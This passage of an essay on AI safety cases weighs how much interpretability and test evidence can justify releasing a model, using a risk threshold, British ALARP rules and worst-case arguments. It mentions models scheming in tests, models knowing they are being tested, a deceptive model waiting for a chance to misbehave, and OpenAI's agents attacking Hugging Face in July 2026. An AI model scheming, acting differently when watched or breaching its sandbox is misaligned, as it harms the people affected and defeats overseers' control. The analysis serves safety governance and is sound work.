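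Bowman partly addressed the complaint in a talk he gave before the paper appeared. He prefers the weaker name "risk report" because AI safety doesn't yet have rigorous methods grounded in decades of failure statistics. OpenAI's training guidelines also address part of the complaint, since they apply before a model is finished, though OpenAI doesn't present them as a reply.

The criticism is fair, but better records of development decisions would not reveal what the model learned in training. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, because people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for much simpler software. Their example of a safety case uses interpretability as one piece of evidence among many. The interpretability evidence would show that fewer than X% of examples indicate that the model knew it was being tested, but they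 don't specify X. They also mention a training technique that reduced scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. If 1% is the rate per opportunity, a model with a million opportunities could still scheme up to 10,000 times.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

The kinds of claim that explanations might support are useful for different decisions.

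| Claim | A decision it could help to justify | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation matches the model on average | Using it to debug the model or choose further tests | Rare inputs on which the explanation is wrong |
| Failures have probability at most $\delta$ on $D$ | Releasing a model whose failures are limited and reversible | Attackers, or any other large change in the inputs |
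| No input in $S$ causes a failure | Letting a system control a narrow task with restricted inputs | An input outside $S$, or a bad definition of failure |
| The model is less likely to be deceptive | Choosing between models, or deciding how much monitoring one needs | A detection rate lower than the developers thought |

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Let $B$ be the benefit of releasing a model compared with the best alternative, $L$ the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and $p$ the probability that it does. On average, release is worthwhile only if
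$$p<\frac{B}{L}.$$
If the loss is 20 times the benefit, the limit is 5%, so an audit that lowers the risk from 10% to 2.8% would change the decision. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the limit is 0.01%, and the same audit would not be nearly enough by itself.

The audit can still contribute. If we ignore catastrophes caused by honest models, $p$ is the probability that the model is deceptive multiplied by the probability that a deceptive model gets past the safeguards and causes a catastrophe. Before the audit, the second probability has to be below one in 1,000 to meet the 0.01% limit. After the audit, one in about 280 is enough. That is about three and a half times as high, but most of the reduction in risk still has to come from the safeguards.

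$B$ depends on the alternatives to releasing the model. If an older, better understood model provides 90% of the benefit, releasing the new one adds only the remaining 10%, so the acceptable risk is ten times lower. Delay may also sacrifice little benefit, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The acceptable risk is higher if withholding a model is itself dangerous, for example because the model could find security flaws before attackers do. Developers may also argue, sometimes correctly, that a less careful competitor will release something similar anyway, but every developer in a race can make that argument.

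British safety regulation also requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that doesn't depend on a fixed limit. Developers must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. By this standard, a developer who left out a cheap and useful probe couldn't defend the choice by saying that the risk was already low. But the developer wouldn't have to provide a proof that nobody knows how to produce.

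### The case for worst-case evidence, and its limits

People who demand a worst-case guarantee can point out that attackers choose inputs to make a model fail, and that a deceptive model could wait for a good opportunity to misbehave. Average performance in ordinary use doesn't show how the model would behave in either case. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so failures could happen in many places at once. After some catastrophes, nobody would be able to pause access and write a better test. If developers can't show that a model is reliable enough for a role in which one failure would be irreversible, they can decline to give it that role.

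One objection to requiring proof for every possible input is that no deployed technology meets that standard. As Feakins and colleagues note, a nuclear plant always has some risk of a radiological spill, however small. No one demonstrated the billion-hour target for aircraft software by testing, either. Such a rule would prohibit all of today's general-purpose language models, and a failed proof wouldn't show which of them were dangerous.

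The comparison with aircraft is a good answer to a demand for certainty, but it doesn't justify relying on average scores. Aircraft aren't guaranteed against every failure, but engineers know how they are designed, and investigators can learn from decades of accidents. The developers of a new model have much less of both kinds of knowledge. The comparison therefore supports asking for more outside protection while explanations remain incomplete.

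Worst-case claims are also easier to establish for the simple systems around a network than for the network itself. If a model has no credentials for a bank account, engineers may be able to prove that the permission system will refuse a transfer whatever the model writes. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access for a similar reason. But a badly built barrier can fail, and OpenAI says its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Barriers also become less useful as people give models more to do. A coding assistant that needs the internet and a company's files could misuse that access, so the decision to grant it depends much more on evidence about the model.
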